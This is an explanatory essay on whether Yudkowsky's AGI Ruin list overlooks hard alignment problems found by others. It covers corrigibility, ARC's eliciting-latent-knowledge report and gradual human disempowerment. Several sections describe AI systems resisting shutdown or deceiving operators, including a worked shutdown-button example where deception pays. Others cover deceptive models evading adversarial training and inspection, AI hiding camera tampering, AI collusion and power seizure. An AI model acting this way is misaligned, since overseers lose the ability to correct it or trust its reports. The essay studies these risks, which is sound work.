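# Hard Alignment Problems Raised Outside the Pessimist Circle: What the Lists of Lethalities Underweight

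## The list of lethalities and its claim about the field

AI alignment is the study of how to build advanced AI systems so that running them turns out well. *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives 43 numbered reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, is likely to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, posted the essay on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. He, his colleague Nate Soares and others there make up a pessimist circle who think catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone soon builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

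Most of the list's 43 items are about machines, but the last six are about people. In those six, Yudkowsky writes that the field of AI safety does not find lethal difficulties unless he points them out, and that he has no peer who could have written the list (the no-peer claim).

Researchers outside the circle have also raised hard problems. People could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, even without an AI takeover. AI systems could conflict with each other. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power. Even a well-meaning developer has to choose whose values an AI should follow when people disagree. Whether any of these problems counts against the no-peer claim depends on what Yudkowsky accepts as success in alignment and on exactly what he wrote about his colleagues.

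### Alignment, corrigibility and pivotal acts

The word "alignment" has a wide and a narrow sense. Arbital's reference page *AI alignment* gives the wide one, which is developing advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". "Good" is a placeholder for an idea still under debate. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* splits the subject into "aimability", the narrow sense, which means getting an AI to do what its maker or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft", which means choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. On that account, almost all technical work is about aimability. When the AI serves one person or one organisation, aimability amounts to single-user alignment.

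Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper co-written by Yudkowsky, sets four requirements. A corrigible system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair its safety measures when they break, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' control as it changes, which includes building new agents only if they are corrigible too.

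Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist being switched off or having its goal changed, because an agent that maximises some quantity will usually get more of it by staying on and keeping its present goal. This is true even if the agent can work out that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Soares and colleagues argue that penalising deception does not solve the problem, because the agent still has reason to search for deceit that the penalty's definition misses.

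They studied the problem in a toy model with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they leave it alone, the agent is scored on its ordinary goal. If they press it, the agent gets a fixed reward, c, for shutting down.

Suppose the agent gets 10 points for running normally and c points if the programmers press the button, which they will do with probability 0.5. Deceiving them lowers the chance of a press to 0.1 but also lowers the payoff for running normally to 9. Honesty is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c on average and deception is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c, so the agent does better by deceiving them whenever c is below 7.75. If c is large, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed. Suppose frightening the programmers raises the chance of a press to 0.9 and again lowers the payoff for running normally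 to 9. The agent then gains by frightening them whenever c is above 10.25.

Soares and colleagues proved both results in general form. In this small model, setting c equal to what the agent could earn by running removes both incentives, because the agent is then indifferent to the button. But the team found no scheme that demonstrably met all their requirements, and ten years later *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still reported little progress on goals that are both useful and corrigible. The theorems are about idealised agents that maximise expected utility. The pessimists' case also requires that training a neural network will produce such an agent, which the theorems do not show.

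A pivotal act is a large action, taken with an early powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors companies use to train AI. He offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take, not as a recommendation. He also denies that an AI weak enough to be safe could carry out a pivotal act, because if people could stop every other AGI project without a dangerous AI, they could do it now.

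### One try, and no reliable way to instil goals

The list has three sections. Section A, items 1 to 9, is about why the problem allows no second attempt. Yudkowsky argues that nothing limits AI to human-level ability, and that a sufficiently capable system could become independent of human infrastructure through almost any channel to the outside world. His example is an AI that emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, persuades somebody to mix the proteins that come back, and uses the result to build, in stages, microscopic machines that copy themselves.

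Researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, but they can't learn from a mistake that kills them. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of the "first critical try" and attributes most of the danger to it. He writes that with unlimited retries, humanity would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. Holding back does not solve the problem, because he estimates that two years after one actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Somebody therefore has to succeed on the first try at aligning a system strong enough for a pivotal act.

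In Section B, items 10 to 36, Yudkowsky explains why he expects training to fail at this. Developers cannot train an AI on the most dangerous cases, since a failure there would be fatal, so any good behaviour they instil in safe conditions has to carry over to very different ones. His main evidence that it will not carry over is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet humans ended up wanting many other things and invented contraception. He expects the same of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its errors. He acknowledges that he is arguing from one case, but thinks the only known instance of an optimiser producing general intelligence deserves great weight.

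He adds that abilities should survive the change of conditions better than goals do, because false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which training corrects. A wrong goal may produce no error as long as the AI behaves well on the cases its trainers test. He considers human feedback a poor remedy, because raters make systematic mistakes and an AI that maximises their approval will exploit those mistakes. He doesn't think looking inside the network solves the problem either. Nobody could say in 2022 what a large network was thinking, and training against a detector of bad thoughts also favours bad thoughts that the detector misses.

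In item 24, Yudkowsky describes two routes to a safe AGI and rejects both. The first is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection and needs no off switch. He proposed a version of this in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition, but considers it too complicated for a first try. The second is to build a corrigible AI, which wants something else but still lets people correct it. He considers this slightly less hopeless, but compares it to teaching a machine that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555 for 222 + 222 alone. In his view, the training may hold on the examples it used but will probably fail outside them. Items 34 and 35 deal with AI systems that bargain with each other and leave humans out.

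Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

### The bar for success

Yudkowsky sees difficulties of this size even though he demands very little of an aligned AI. In a note before the first item, he says that he is not asking for proofs, certainty, a perfect match with human values or answers to moral dilemmas on which reasonable people differ. His standard is that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He would be satisfied with an AGI that carries out a pivotal task with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

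The two versions differ slightly, since a disaster that killed seven billion people and spared the rest would pass the first and not the second. The difference matters little to Yudkowsky. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting below certain death for everyone, and that whoever manages it could bring the risk under five per cent with slightly more effort. Soares defends the same reasoning in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* (2022) by comparing the problem to finding a randomised circuit. Once you have one that gives the right answer 51 per cent of the time, he argues, pushing the figure much higher is probably not hard. He stresses that the AI must also be strong enough to be useful, since AI systems that will not destroy the world already exist and do not help.

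Many bad futures meet this bar. If an AI carries out a pivotal act for a dictator who then rules the survivors permanently, its makers have solved alignment in the list's sense. They have also solved it if everyone survives but has no say over the economy or government, or if the AI enforces one faction's values on everyone else forever. A war between AI systems meets the first version of the bar if anyone survives it.

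Neither man considers such futures good. Soares writes in his essay that safety is a stand-in for the real goal, which is that things go very well in the long run. The bar reflects a judgement about where the difficulty lies, and that judgement could be mistaken. If keeping people alive turns out to be easier than Yudkowsky thinks, then much of the difference between a good future and a terrible one lies in the part he set aside. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes a similar view that outcomes are all or nothing and depend on alignment alone, which it describes as common among people who expect superintelligence.

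### Items 38 to 43

Section C is about the researchers. In item 37, Yudkowsky describes the familiar pattern in which a bright young scientist underestimates a problem, fails, and becomes a cynical veteran. If the first big failure kills everyone, no veterans will be left to warn the next generation, so he thinks people have to adopt the veteran's pessimism in advance. This is why he cares so much about who can see a difficulty before it causes a failure.

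In item 38 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky says the AI safety field is not "remotely productive" on its lethal problems. He blames selection, writing that almost everyone in the field works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish, because this work gets funded and they would fail at harder problems. He adds that the field has no "recognition function" for telling real progress from apparent progress, so another billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

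In item 39, Yudkowsky says he worked these things out "using the null string as input", programmer's terms for having had no prompting. He has little hope that people who waited for someone else to persuade them will do real alignment work. They lack, in his view, the ability to "notice lethal difficulties without Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing you into noticing them". He does not know how to teach this ability, and suspects it is linked to "security mindset", the habit computer security experts have of looking for ways a system will fail. He also doubts that money can buy it. In item 40, he doubts that celebrated thinkers from other fields would do much better if paid five million dollars each, since they made their names where results come quickly and anyone can check them. He thinks the odds are somewhat better for gifted people in their twenties who have done the reading.

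Item 41 of *AGI Ruin* makes the no-peer claim most plainly. Yudkowsky argues that reading the document and agreeing with it does not make someone a core alignment researcher. That takes "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you", which he says is also what makes someone his peer. He notes that nobody else had written such a list, even though he had been busy with other things for about five years. He had entered the field twenty-one years before and had tried hard to find a replacement before his health declined. He concludes from the fact that he was still the one writing the list that "humanity still has only one gamepiece that can do that".

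In the same item, he concedes that some of his analysis is guaranteed to be mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction", and says that noticing and fixing the flaws takes the same ability as writing the list. So a researcher who found a real gap in the list would show the talent he says is missing. This seems a fairer test than the first one, because someone who had thought just as hard but concluded that the worst dangers lay elsewhere would have written a different document and failed the first test.

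The inference from "nobody wrote it" to "nobody could" is also weak. Yudkowsky considers one other explanation, that somebody knew all of it but could not write clearly, and does not put much hope in it. He does not mention in item 41 that a capable colleague might have disagreed with many of the items, though replies from people who disagreed began to appear within two weeks.

In item 42, Yudkowsky complains that no organisation has a plan for survival that holds up when he examines it. In item 43, he describes a world that would survive, where the whole job of pointing out lethal problems is not left to "one tired guy with health problems". Many people there suggest problems that could kill everyone, and doing so gives them no special status. Others respond with a plan or a reason why the problem should not occur, instead of the "uncomfortable shrug" that people offer in our world.

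These passages belong to the June 2022 text. The edition on MIRI's website, dated 21 May 2025, has a shorter Section C that omits items 37 and 39 to 42. It also drops the personal form of the no-peer claim and the reference to the tired guy. Parts of items 38 and 43 remain without their numbers, including the charge that the field makes no real progress and could not recognise progress. A new passage compares the builders of AGI unfavourably with ordinary bridge engineers. Yudkowsky writes that there is some noise about keeping the bridge and its "pot o' gold" in the correct hands, but none about how strong the steel has to be.

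MIRI's *The Problem*, also from 2025, makes the complaint less personal. It argues that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail, because too few experts can tell a deadly proposal from a sound one, and whoever organised the programme would need the same skill to identify those experts. MIRI no longer relies on the 2022 list's remedy, a pivotal act by the first project to succeed, and instead asks governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide.

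## What would count as a hard problem the list missed

The first detailed answer to the no-peer claim appeared in the comments under the essay. Evan Hubinger, lead author of a 2019 paper on how training can produce a model with goals of its own, called it a "ridiculously unfair criticism" to say that somebody else should have written the list already. Every overview of AI safety has to leave something out, so no two will have the same contents. Many of Yudkowsky's items also answer particular bad plans, and there are too many bad plans for anyone to have rebutted them all in advance.

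Hubinger was still confident that he, Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea in the list. He named earlier work for each of items 1 to 36 except 11 and 34, which he set aside as replies to bad plans. Then he picked three items at random and quoted the earlier passages that covered them.

This check gave mixed results. Item 14 is about dangers that may first appear once an AI could really defeat its makers, and Hubinger's 2019 paper had described a deceptive model that watches for a good opportunity to act against its programmers. Item 15 is a weaker match, as another reader pointed out. Yudkowsky argues there that a sudden jump in ability may break many safety properties at once, while Ngo's passage made only the case that a fast jump was likely. The same reader thought Hubinger's older passage was far from matching item 32. Yudkowsky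 argues in that item that a system able to imitate human writing really well would need powerful thinking of its own, while Hubinger's passage was about whether imitation could compete with other training methods.

Even a perfect match would leave open whether the person who published the idea had reached it without Yudkowsky. One reader remembered Hubinger's 2019 paper as "prompted" and guessed that Yudkowsky had seen it as a publishable version of something he already knew. Hubinger and Garrabrant both worked at MIRI when the list came out, so their work is weak evidence of what people outside the pessimist circle can do.

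### Hubinger's five difficulties

Yudkowsky replied that his list was certainly incomplete and invited Hubinger to name some foreseeable difficulties that he had left out. "Bonus points if any of them weren't invented by me," he wrote, adding that few people realise how much of the field is him "wearing various trenchcoats". Hubinger gave five off the top of his head:

- Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it on them, can never guarantee that the model is not deceptive, because it could wait for a signal that it can easily check but its trainers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number.
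- Even perfect tools for looking inside a finished model cannot prove that it is safe to someone with no access to its training, because a deceptive model might have steered that training so as to hide its deception behind something like encryption.
- Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out a general method for telling from a program's code whether its behaviour has some property, so inspection cannot in general select for good behaviour, although it may find an internal feature that guarantees it.
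- If developers tilt training towards models of a certain kind, such as fast ones, that tilt need not carry over to a search for algorithms that the model runs itself.
- A model that cares only about its next step may still deceive people, for example because it cooperates with other versions of itself.

Yudkowsky urged him to turn these into a post and to keep going for as long as he could. He said he had been trying to list difficulties "more central than those", but thought many people would benefit from reading a hundred non-central ones. He questioned the importance of the five, but did not dispute any of them or say that he had found them first. Another reader replied that people probably disagree about which difficulties are central.

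### Ten difficulties from a report on hidden knowledge

Christiano helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, and he ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, when the list appeared. His reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties and that few researchers focus on the problems most relevant to survival. These two points make up much of Yudkowsky's complaint about the field.

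Christiano's last disagreement is with the no-peer claim. He thinks the list is mostly rhetoric or teaching, which other researchers had no reason to prioritize. Since it mainly collects points people had made before, he argues, it is better evidence about Yudkowsky as a writer than about who can do the research. He also thinks other people are making more careful arguments about more important difficulties. His example is ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, which he says describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones in the list. He estimates that about half of the ten overlap with the list and considers the other half more important, if anything, because they affect realistic plans for alignment.

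*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) came out in December 2021, six months before the list. It uses the example of an AI that operates the many devices in a high-tech vault built to protect a diamond. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the security camera will show. The AI carries out the actions whose forecast footage looks best to human judges.

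Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. The predictor forecast that footage correctly, so its calculations must contain the information that something was wrong. The researchers therefore want to train a second component, a reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

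Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people already know the answer, and two very different reporters would give the right answer in all of them. One, a "direct translator", puts the predictor's own information into human terms. The other, a "human simulator", works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the owner of the diamond needs the truth. The developers cannot tell from training scores alone which reporter they have.

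The report continues as a game between a builder, who suggests a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a case where that method fails. Suppose the builder asks one person to operate the vault, try to fool the others, and label the results truthfully. A reporter that imitates the ordinary observer would get some answers wrong. The breaker replies that the reporter could instead imitate a thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would do well in training but still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

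The builder's next idea is to have AI assistants teach people whatever they are missing. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. The breaker responds with one of the ten difficulties on Christiano's list, that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than science. Gradient descent keeps any change that improves a model's predictions, whether or not a person could understand it, while science, even when automated, has to move in steps that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model could easily cost much more to train.

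The researchers want a solution that takes only a little more computing power than the unsafe system, because otherwise developers would have a financial reason to build the unsafe one. Suppose training the vault's AI takes 100 units of computing, a developer will accept 10 more for safety, and teaching people everything the AI has learned would take 500. The assistants would use up the 10 extra units long before people caught up, and the AI could still tamper with the camera in ways that nobody understands.

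Yudkowsky comes close to this difficulty without stating it. In items 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin* he argues that people will not be able to check a powerful AI's plans, because the AI will know things they do not, and in item 33 he adds that its concepts will be alien. Christiano and colleagues are more specific, and explain why an obvious way to close this gap in knowledge might fail even with trustworthy helpers. Their argument is tentative. They call it plausible that gradient descent can learn some things more efficiently than people doing science can, and they accept that a builder could defeat the objection by showing that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, about as efficiently.

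The report has a weakness as evidence against the no-peer claim. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and connects it to "ontology identification", a problem MIRI had already studied. Christiano and colleagues say that readers who find the problem important should give MIRI's researchers "significant epistemic credit". They cite Yudkowsky's earlier discussion of what is essentially the human simulator, and relate their builder-and-breaker method to his 2015 essay about foreseeing difficulties. So in the report, people outside the circle discover new obstacles within a problem the circle had helped to pose.

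### Three readings of the no-peer claim

These replies seem to disagree partly because they answer different claims. Yudkowsky's words support at least three:

1. Nobody else could write such a list.
2. Nobody else finds new hard problems.
3. Nobody else finds the central ones.

Hubinger and Christiano wrote mostly about who could write the list. They make a good case that its absence before 2022 is poor evidence that the field lacked talent, since capable people had published most of the ideas and had little reason to collect them. The reader who criticised Hubinger's matches still thought that Yudkowsky had explained more clearly and frankly than the earlier texts why the most likely future looked so bad. That is an achievement, but someone could be very good at finding problems and still lack the skill or the wish to write such a document.

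The claim that nobody else finds new hard problems is more important, because a field that could not find them would depend on one man. A sympathetic reader thought this was Yudkowsky's main complaint, and phrased it as the question of why nobody else seems to discover new elements for the list. Taken literally, the claim is hard to defend after Hubinger's five difficulties and ARC's report, unless they all trace back to Yudkowsky in some way.

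Yudkowsky's reply to Hubinger relies on the remaining claim, the one about central problems. That claim can be true no matter how many discoveries other people have made, as long as those discoveries are minor.

### Four conditions for a counterexample

A fair counterexample to the claims about finding problems should be a hard problem about how AI systems are aimed or how they interact. Someone should have found it without prompting from the pessimists, and Yudkowsky's list should give it too little weight.

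A problem should count as hard if the obvious remedies fail even under generous assumptions and failing to solve it would do grave and lasting damage. A hard problem may still have a solution. Christiano put the chance that ARC's problem has one, even for the worst case, at about 50 per cent. This standard is looser than Yudkowsky's, since he wrote about lethal difficulties and it also covers permanent disasters that don't kill everyone.

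The condition about aiming and interaction limits the comparison to the list's subject. It excludes a new pandemic, which would be a grave problem but not one about AI. A coup carried out with obedient AI qualifies because it depends on whom the AI obeys. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people, is a less obvious case because each AI system might do exactly what its owner asks. It qualifies because the harm comes from what many such systems do together in an economy or a state.

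Some critics find a gap in the list's argument rather than a hard problem it missed. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky takes for granted that an AGI would try to kill everyone. Yudkowsky says before the first item that he assumes readers already know the basic reasons for expecting this. A critic who finds those reasons weak has an objection to the list, but has not found another hard problem.

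Prompting is difficult to define in a small field where nearly everyone has read Yudkowsky. If having read him were enough to disqualify a researcher, the no-peer claim would be true by definition. He does not hold himself to that rule. When a commenter questioned whether he had worked everything out from nothing, he changed his description to a "nearly empty string" of unusual social inputs. He named five earlier writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had told him the subject was important, though he said they had not argued him out of anything. By the same standard, a researcher may learn from Yudkowsky that advanced AI is dangerous and still get credit for a specific problem he did not point out. ARC's report as a whole does not clearly pass, because MIRI had worked on the underlying problem, but the report's argument about the cost of science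 has a better claim.

The last condition needs the most care, because a list can give a problem too little weight in several ways. It may omit the problem or mention it only in passing, as part of an argument about something else. The author may have argued against it, in which case the seriousness of the omission depends on how weak the argument is. The author may also have excluded it on purpose, as Yudkowsky does with his bar for success, which leaves out disputed moral questions and how any survivors fare.

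An absence is the best evidence that he failed to notice something. A deliberate exclusion shows that he did notice, so it can count only against his judgement of what matters. The four candidate problems differ a good deal on this point:

| Problem | What could go wrong | Place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of human influence | People lose their say over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without an AI takeover | Absent; a world with survivors would also meet the bar for success |
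| Conflict and collusion among AI systems | AI systems fight or threaten each other, or work together against people | Items 34 and 35 predict collusion, and their reasoning counts against conflict |
| Misuse and seizure of power | A small group uses obedient AI to gain lasting control | Items 4 to 7 mention rival developers in passing, as people who might destroy the world; the bar excludes rule over survivors |
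| Whose values an AI should follow | Somebody must choose an AI's values for people who disagree | Excluded before item 1; item 24 rejects coherent extrapolated volition as too hard for a first try |

Christiano objects to two of these treatments in his reply. He doubts that early AI systems will cooperate by reading each other's code, as Yudkowsky expects in item 35, because he thinks they will be too messy. He also notes that a developer powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act could use the same power to impose a new world order, and that governments would see the danger. Yudkowsky considers a pivotal act necessary for survival, so his plan creates the risk of a seizure of power, though he does not discuss that risk in the list.

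### Who decides what is central

If Yudkowsky alone decides which problems are central, nobody can refute the claim that only he finds them. He can accept any discovery as real and still call it minor, as he did with Hubinger's five. Appealing to other experts would not help, because he also thinks the field cannot recognise real progress. In item 40, he writes that funders cannot tell good work from bad without him to evaluate it.

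The judgements of Yudkowsky's critics are personal too. Christiano says that the ideas Yudkowsky treats as important mostly reflect Yudkowsky's "idiosyncratic intellectual focus". But when Christiano calls the difficulties ARC describes more important, he is rating his own report by its relevance to the kind of plan he works on. He also doesn't speak for everyone who worries about the four problems in the table. He agrees with Yudkowsky that strong social and political pressures push people to talk more about how AI shifts power, and he seems to regard such talk as a distraction from the risk of an AI takeover.

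Christiano offers to compare forecasts with Yudkowsky on any questions Yudkowsky chooses. He argues that if the past twenty years support Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than people who do not share them. Good forecasts would be a reason to trust Yudkowsky's judgement about which problems are central, but they could not settle the matter, because those problems concern a situation that has not happened yet.

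Yudkowsky might mean that a central difficulty is a basic cause of disaster, while Hubinger's five are only limits on particular safety methods. This distinction is reasonable, but it would exclude much of the list. Item 27 is about the danger of training against a detector of bad thoughts, item 32 is about imitating human writing, and item 35 is about setting AI systems to watch each other. If limits on particular methods belong in the list, so do Hubinger's first and third difficulties.

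A better test, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste, is whether leaving a problem unsolved would still ruin the outcome if researchers had solved every other one. This test could prove the no-peer claim wrong, but the result depends on what "ruin" means. If it means that everyone dies, ARC's problem passes, because an AI that can hide what it knows about its own actions could kill everyone. Christiano and colleagues say that each of their counterexamples leads back to a case in which a powerful AI deliberately and permanently takes power from humanity. A war between AI systems might pass too. The choice of values would usually fail, as would a slow loss of influence that leaves people alive.

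If "ruin" also covers a permanently bad future for the survivors, all four problems in the table can count as hard problems the list missed. Yudkowsky thinks almost all the difficulty lies in keeping anyone alive. Researchers who do not share that view therefore have good reason to call different problems central.

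## Gradual loss of human influence without an AI takeover

In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small, steady improvements in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. A version appeared at ICML, a large machine learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Jan Kulveit works at Charles University in Prague, and none of the six lists MIRI as an affiliation.

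They apply the word "alignment" to whole societies as well as to AI systems. An economy or a state is aligned, in their sense, to the degree that it gives people what they want. They do not claim that today's institutions are just, only that some things now keep them roughly in line with human wishes. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
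2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
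5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect what happens, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Nobody has ever seen an economy without workers or an army without soldiers, so it is easy to credit laws and good intentions for benefits that come from people being needed.

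### How each system could stop needing people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Anyone in a rich country can buy one because farmers, truck drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and most customers have money because their own work is useful to somebody. If AI does that work more cheaply, money stops flowing to workers, and firms lose their reason to make what workers want.

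Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do harder ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to decide what to calculate. AI may take over both. In a simple model based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages in the early years would not refute the argument.

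Several pressures push firms to replace people with AI. A company that has people check every decision may lose to one that doesn't. An AI system can be copied in moments, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few equivalent obligations for AI. Workers and firms may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon, which makes the replacement happen sooner.

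The result could be mild or severe. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, though entertainment might still be nearly free.

Kulveit and colleagues borrow an evolutionary view of culture, in which ideas, customs and works of art compete to spread. Some spread because they help people and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now they have all needed people to carry them on, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief going without any human followers.

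The researchers' early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out the same personality in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted partly because machines reproduce it easily. For a mild form of cultural disempowerment, they point to Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom have a thriving artistic life but little influence over the countries they live in.

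States depend on people for taxes, administration and force. Governments that live on income such as oil revenue, which political scientists call "rentier states", tend to answer less to their citizens. Taxes on AI companies could put most governments in that position. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. An AI security force would remove both dangers, and AI surveillance could break up protests before they start. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

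The rentier state is a good analogy for part of the argument, because it shows that a government can neglect its citizens once it stops needing their money. But rentier states still have human rulers, so the analogy supports only the claim that most people, but not everyone, could lose influence.

### How losses could spread and become permanent

These systems can correct each other, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion influences governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same channels can also carry harmful influence. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.

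They also argue that using one system to repair another can leave people more exposed. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but people now depend on the state for their living just as the state stops depending on them for revenue. Similarly, regulating AI-made culture gives officials more power over what citizens read and watch. Giving voters more direct power over the state makes the state more vulnerable to a culture that has already gone wrong.

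*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of regaining it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and the person in charge, and the danger is in losing that ability. This test is stricter than a falling share of wealth or jobs, since a population with no jobs could still have working courts and elections. Kulveit and colleagues think the test could be met because of the loops they describe. People have used each of money, votes, strikes and protests to recover the others, but in these loops all four would weaken together.

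These scenarios also assume uninterrupted technological progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in its critique of them. If progress stalled while many industries still depended on human workers, those workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

### An illustration with shares of wealth

Suppose people own 90 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows 15 per cent a year. The other 10 per cent belongs to AI-run firms that answer to no individual, and it grows 20 per cent a year. After *t* years the ratio of human wealth to the firms' wealth is 9 × (1.15 ÷ 1.20)^*t*. The firms' wealth equals human wealth when *t* = ln 9 ÷ ln(1.20 ÷ 1.15), which is about 52 years.

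| Years | Human share of wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 times |
| 10 | 85% | 4 times |
| 25 | 76% | 33 times |
| 52 | 50% | about 1,400 times |
| 100 | 11% | about 1.2 million times |

People in this example get richer every year, so they would see no warning in their own bank accounts. Their disempowerment is relative, but it could become absolute if the firms bid up the price of something that people need and nobody can make more of, such as land.

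The human share declines because the firms' wealth grows five percentage points faster each year. If both kinds of wealth grow at the same rate, the human share stays at 90 per cent. If the gap lasts ten years and then closes, the share settles at about 85 per cent. A tax that took a quarter of the firms' yearly gains would cut their growth from 20 to 15 per cent and stop the decline. The numbers are invented, and they show only that a small advantage in growth can make a large difference if it lasts. The dispute is over whether firms of this kind would exist, and whether they would keep growing faster than the investments of people who can use the same AI.

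### The objection that somebody would still own the AI

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks humans probably would not all lose power if the technical problem of alignment were solved. In his view, the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans. He accepts that everyone could still lose power with alignment solved, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

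He argues that people have sources of income other than wages. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, anyone can run more copies, so competition should push their pay down towards the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could tax whatever was left. Even if competition forces owners to let AI run their businesses unsupervised, they can still keep the profits. In the illustration, people would put their money into the firms that grow 20 per cent a year.

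Davidson expects wealthy humans to keep control of culture as well, because they decide what sells. He also expects that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. As for the state, he doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose everything. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to make a deal.

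Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues that they would not even need a deal. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power, so each will ask an AI whether a proposed change would take it away, and will refuse if it would. He adds that keeping everyone else alive would be cheap, since feeding all of humanity costs about one per cent of world GDP today and would cost a smaller share of a much larger economy.

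Kulveit replied to Davidson that they disagree partly about what "aligned" means. He thinks all humans could lose power without any misalignment if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He concedes the point if an aligned AI has to carry out something like humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Davidson said that even with the weaker kind of alignment, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

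They also disagree about how safe ownership is. Property rights exist because states enforce them, so people who live on investments depend entirely on the state. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, pointed out that a worker can earn more after losing her savings, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. He also noted in 2025 that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies that were still private. Davidson answered that such rules favour the people who are allowed to invest, which would concentrate wealth among humans rather than move it to AI.

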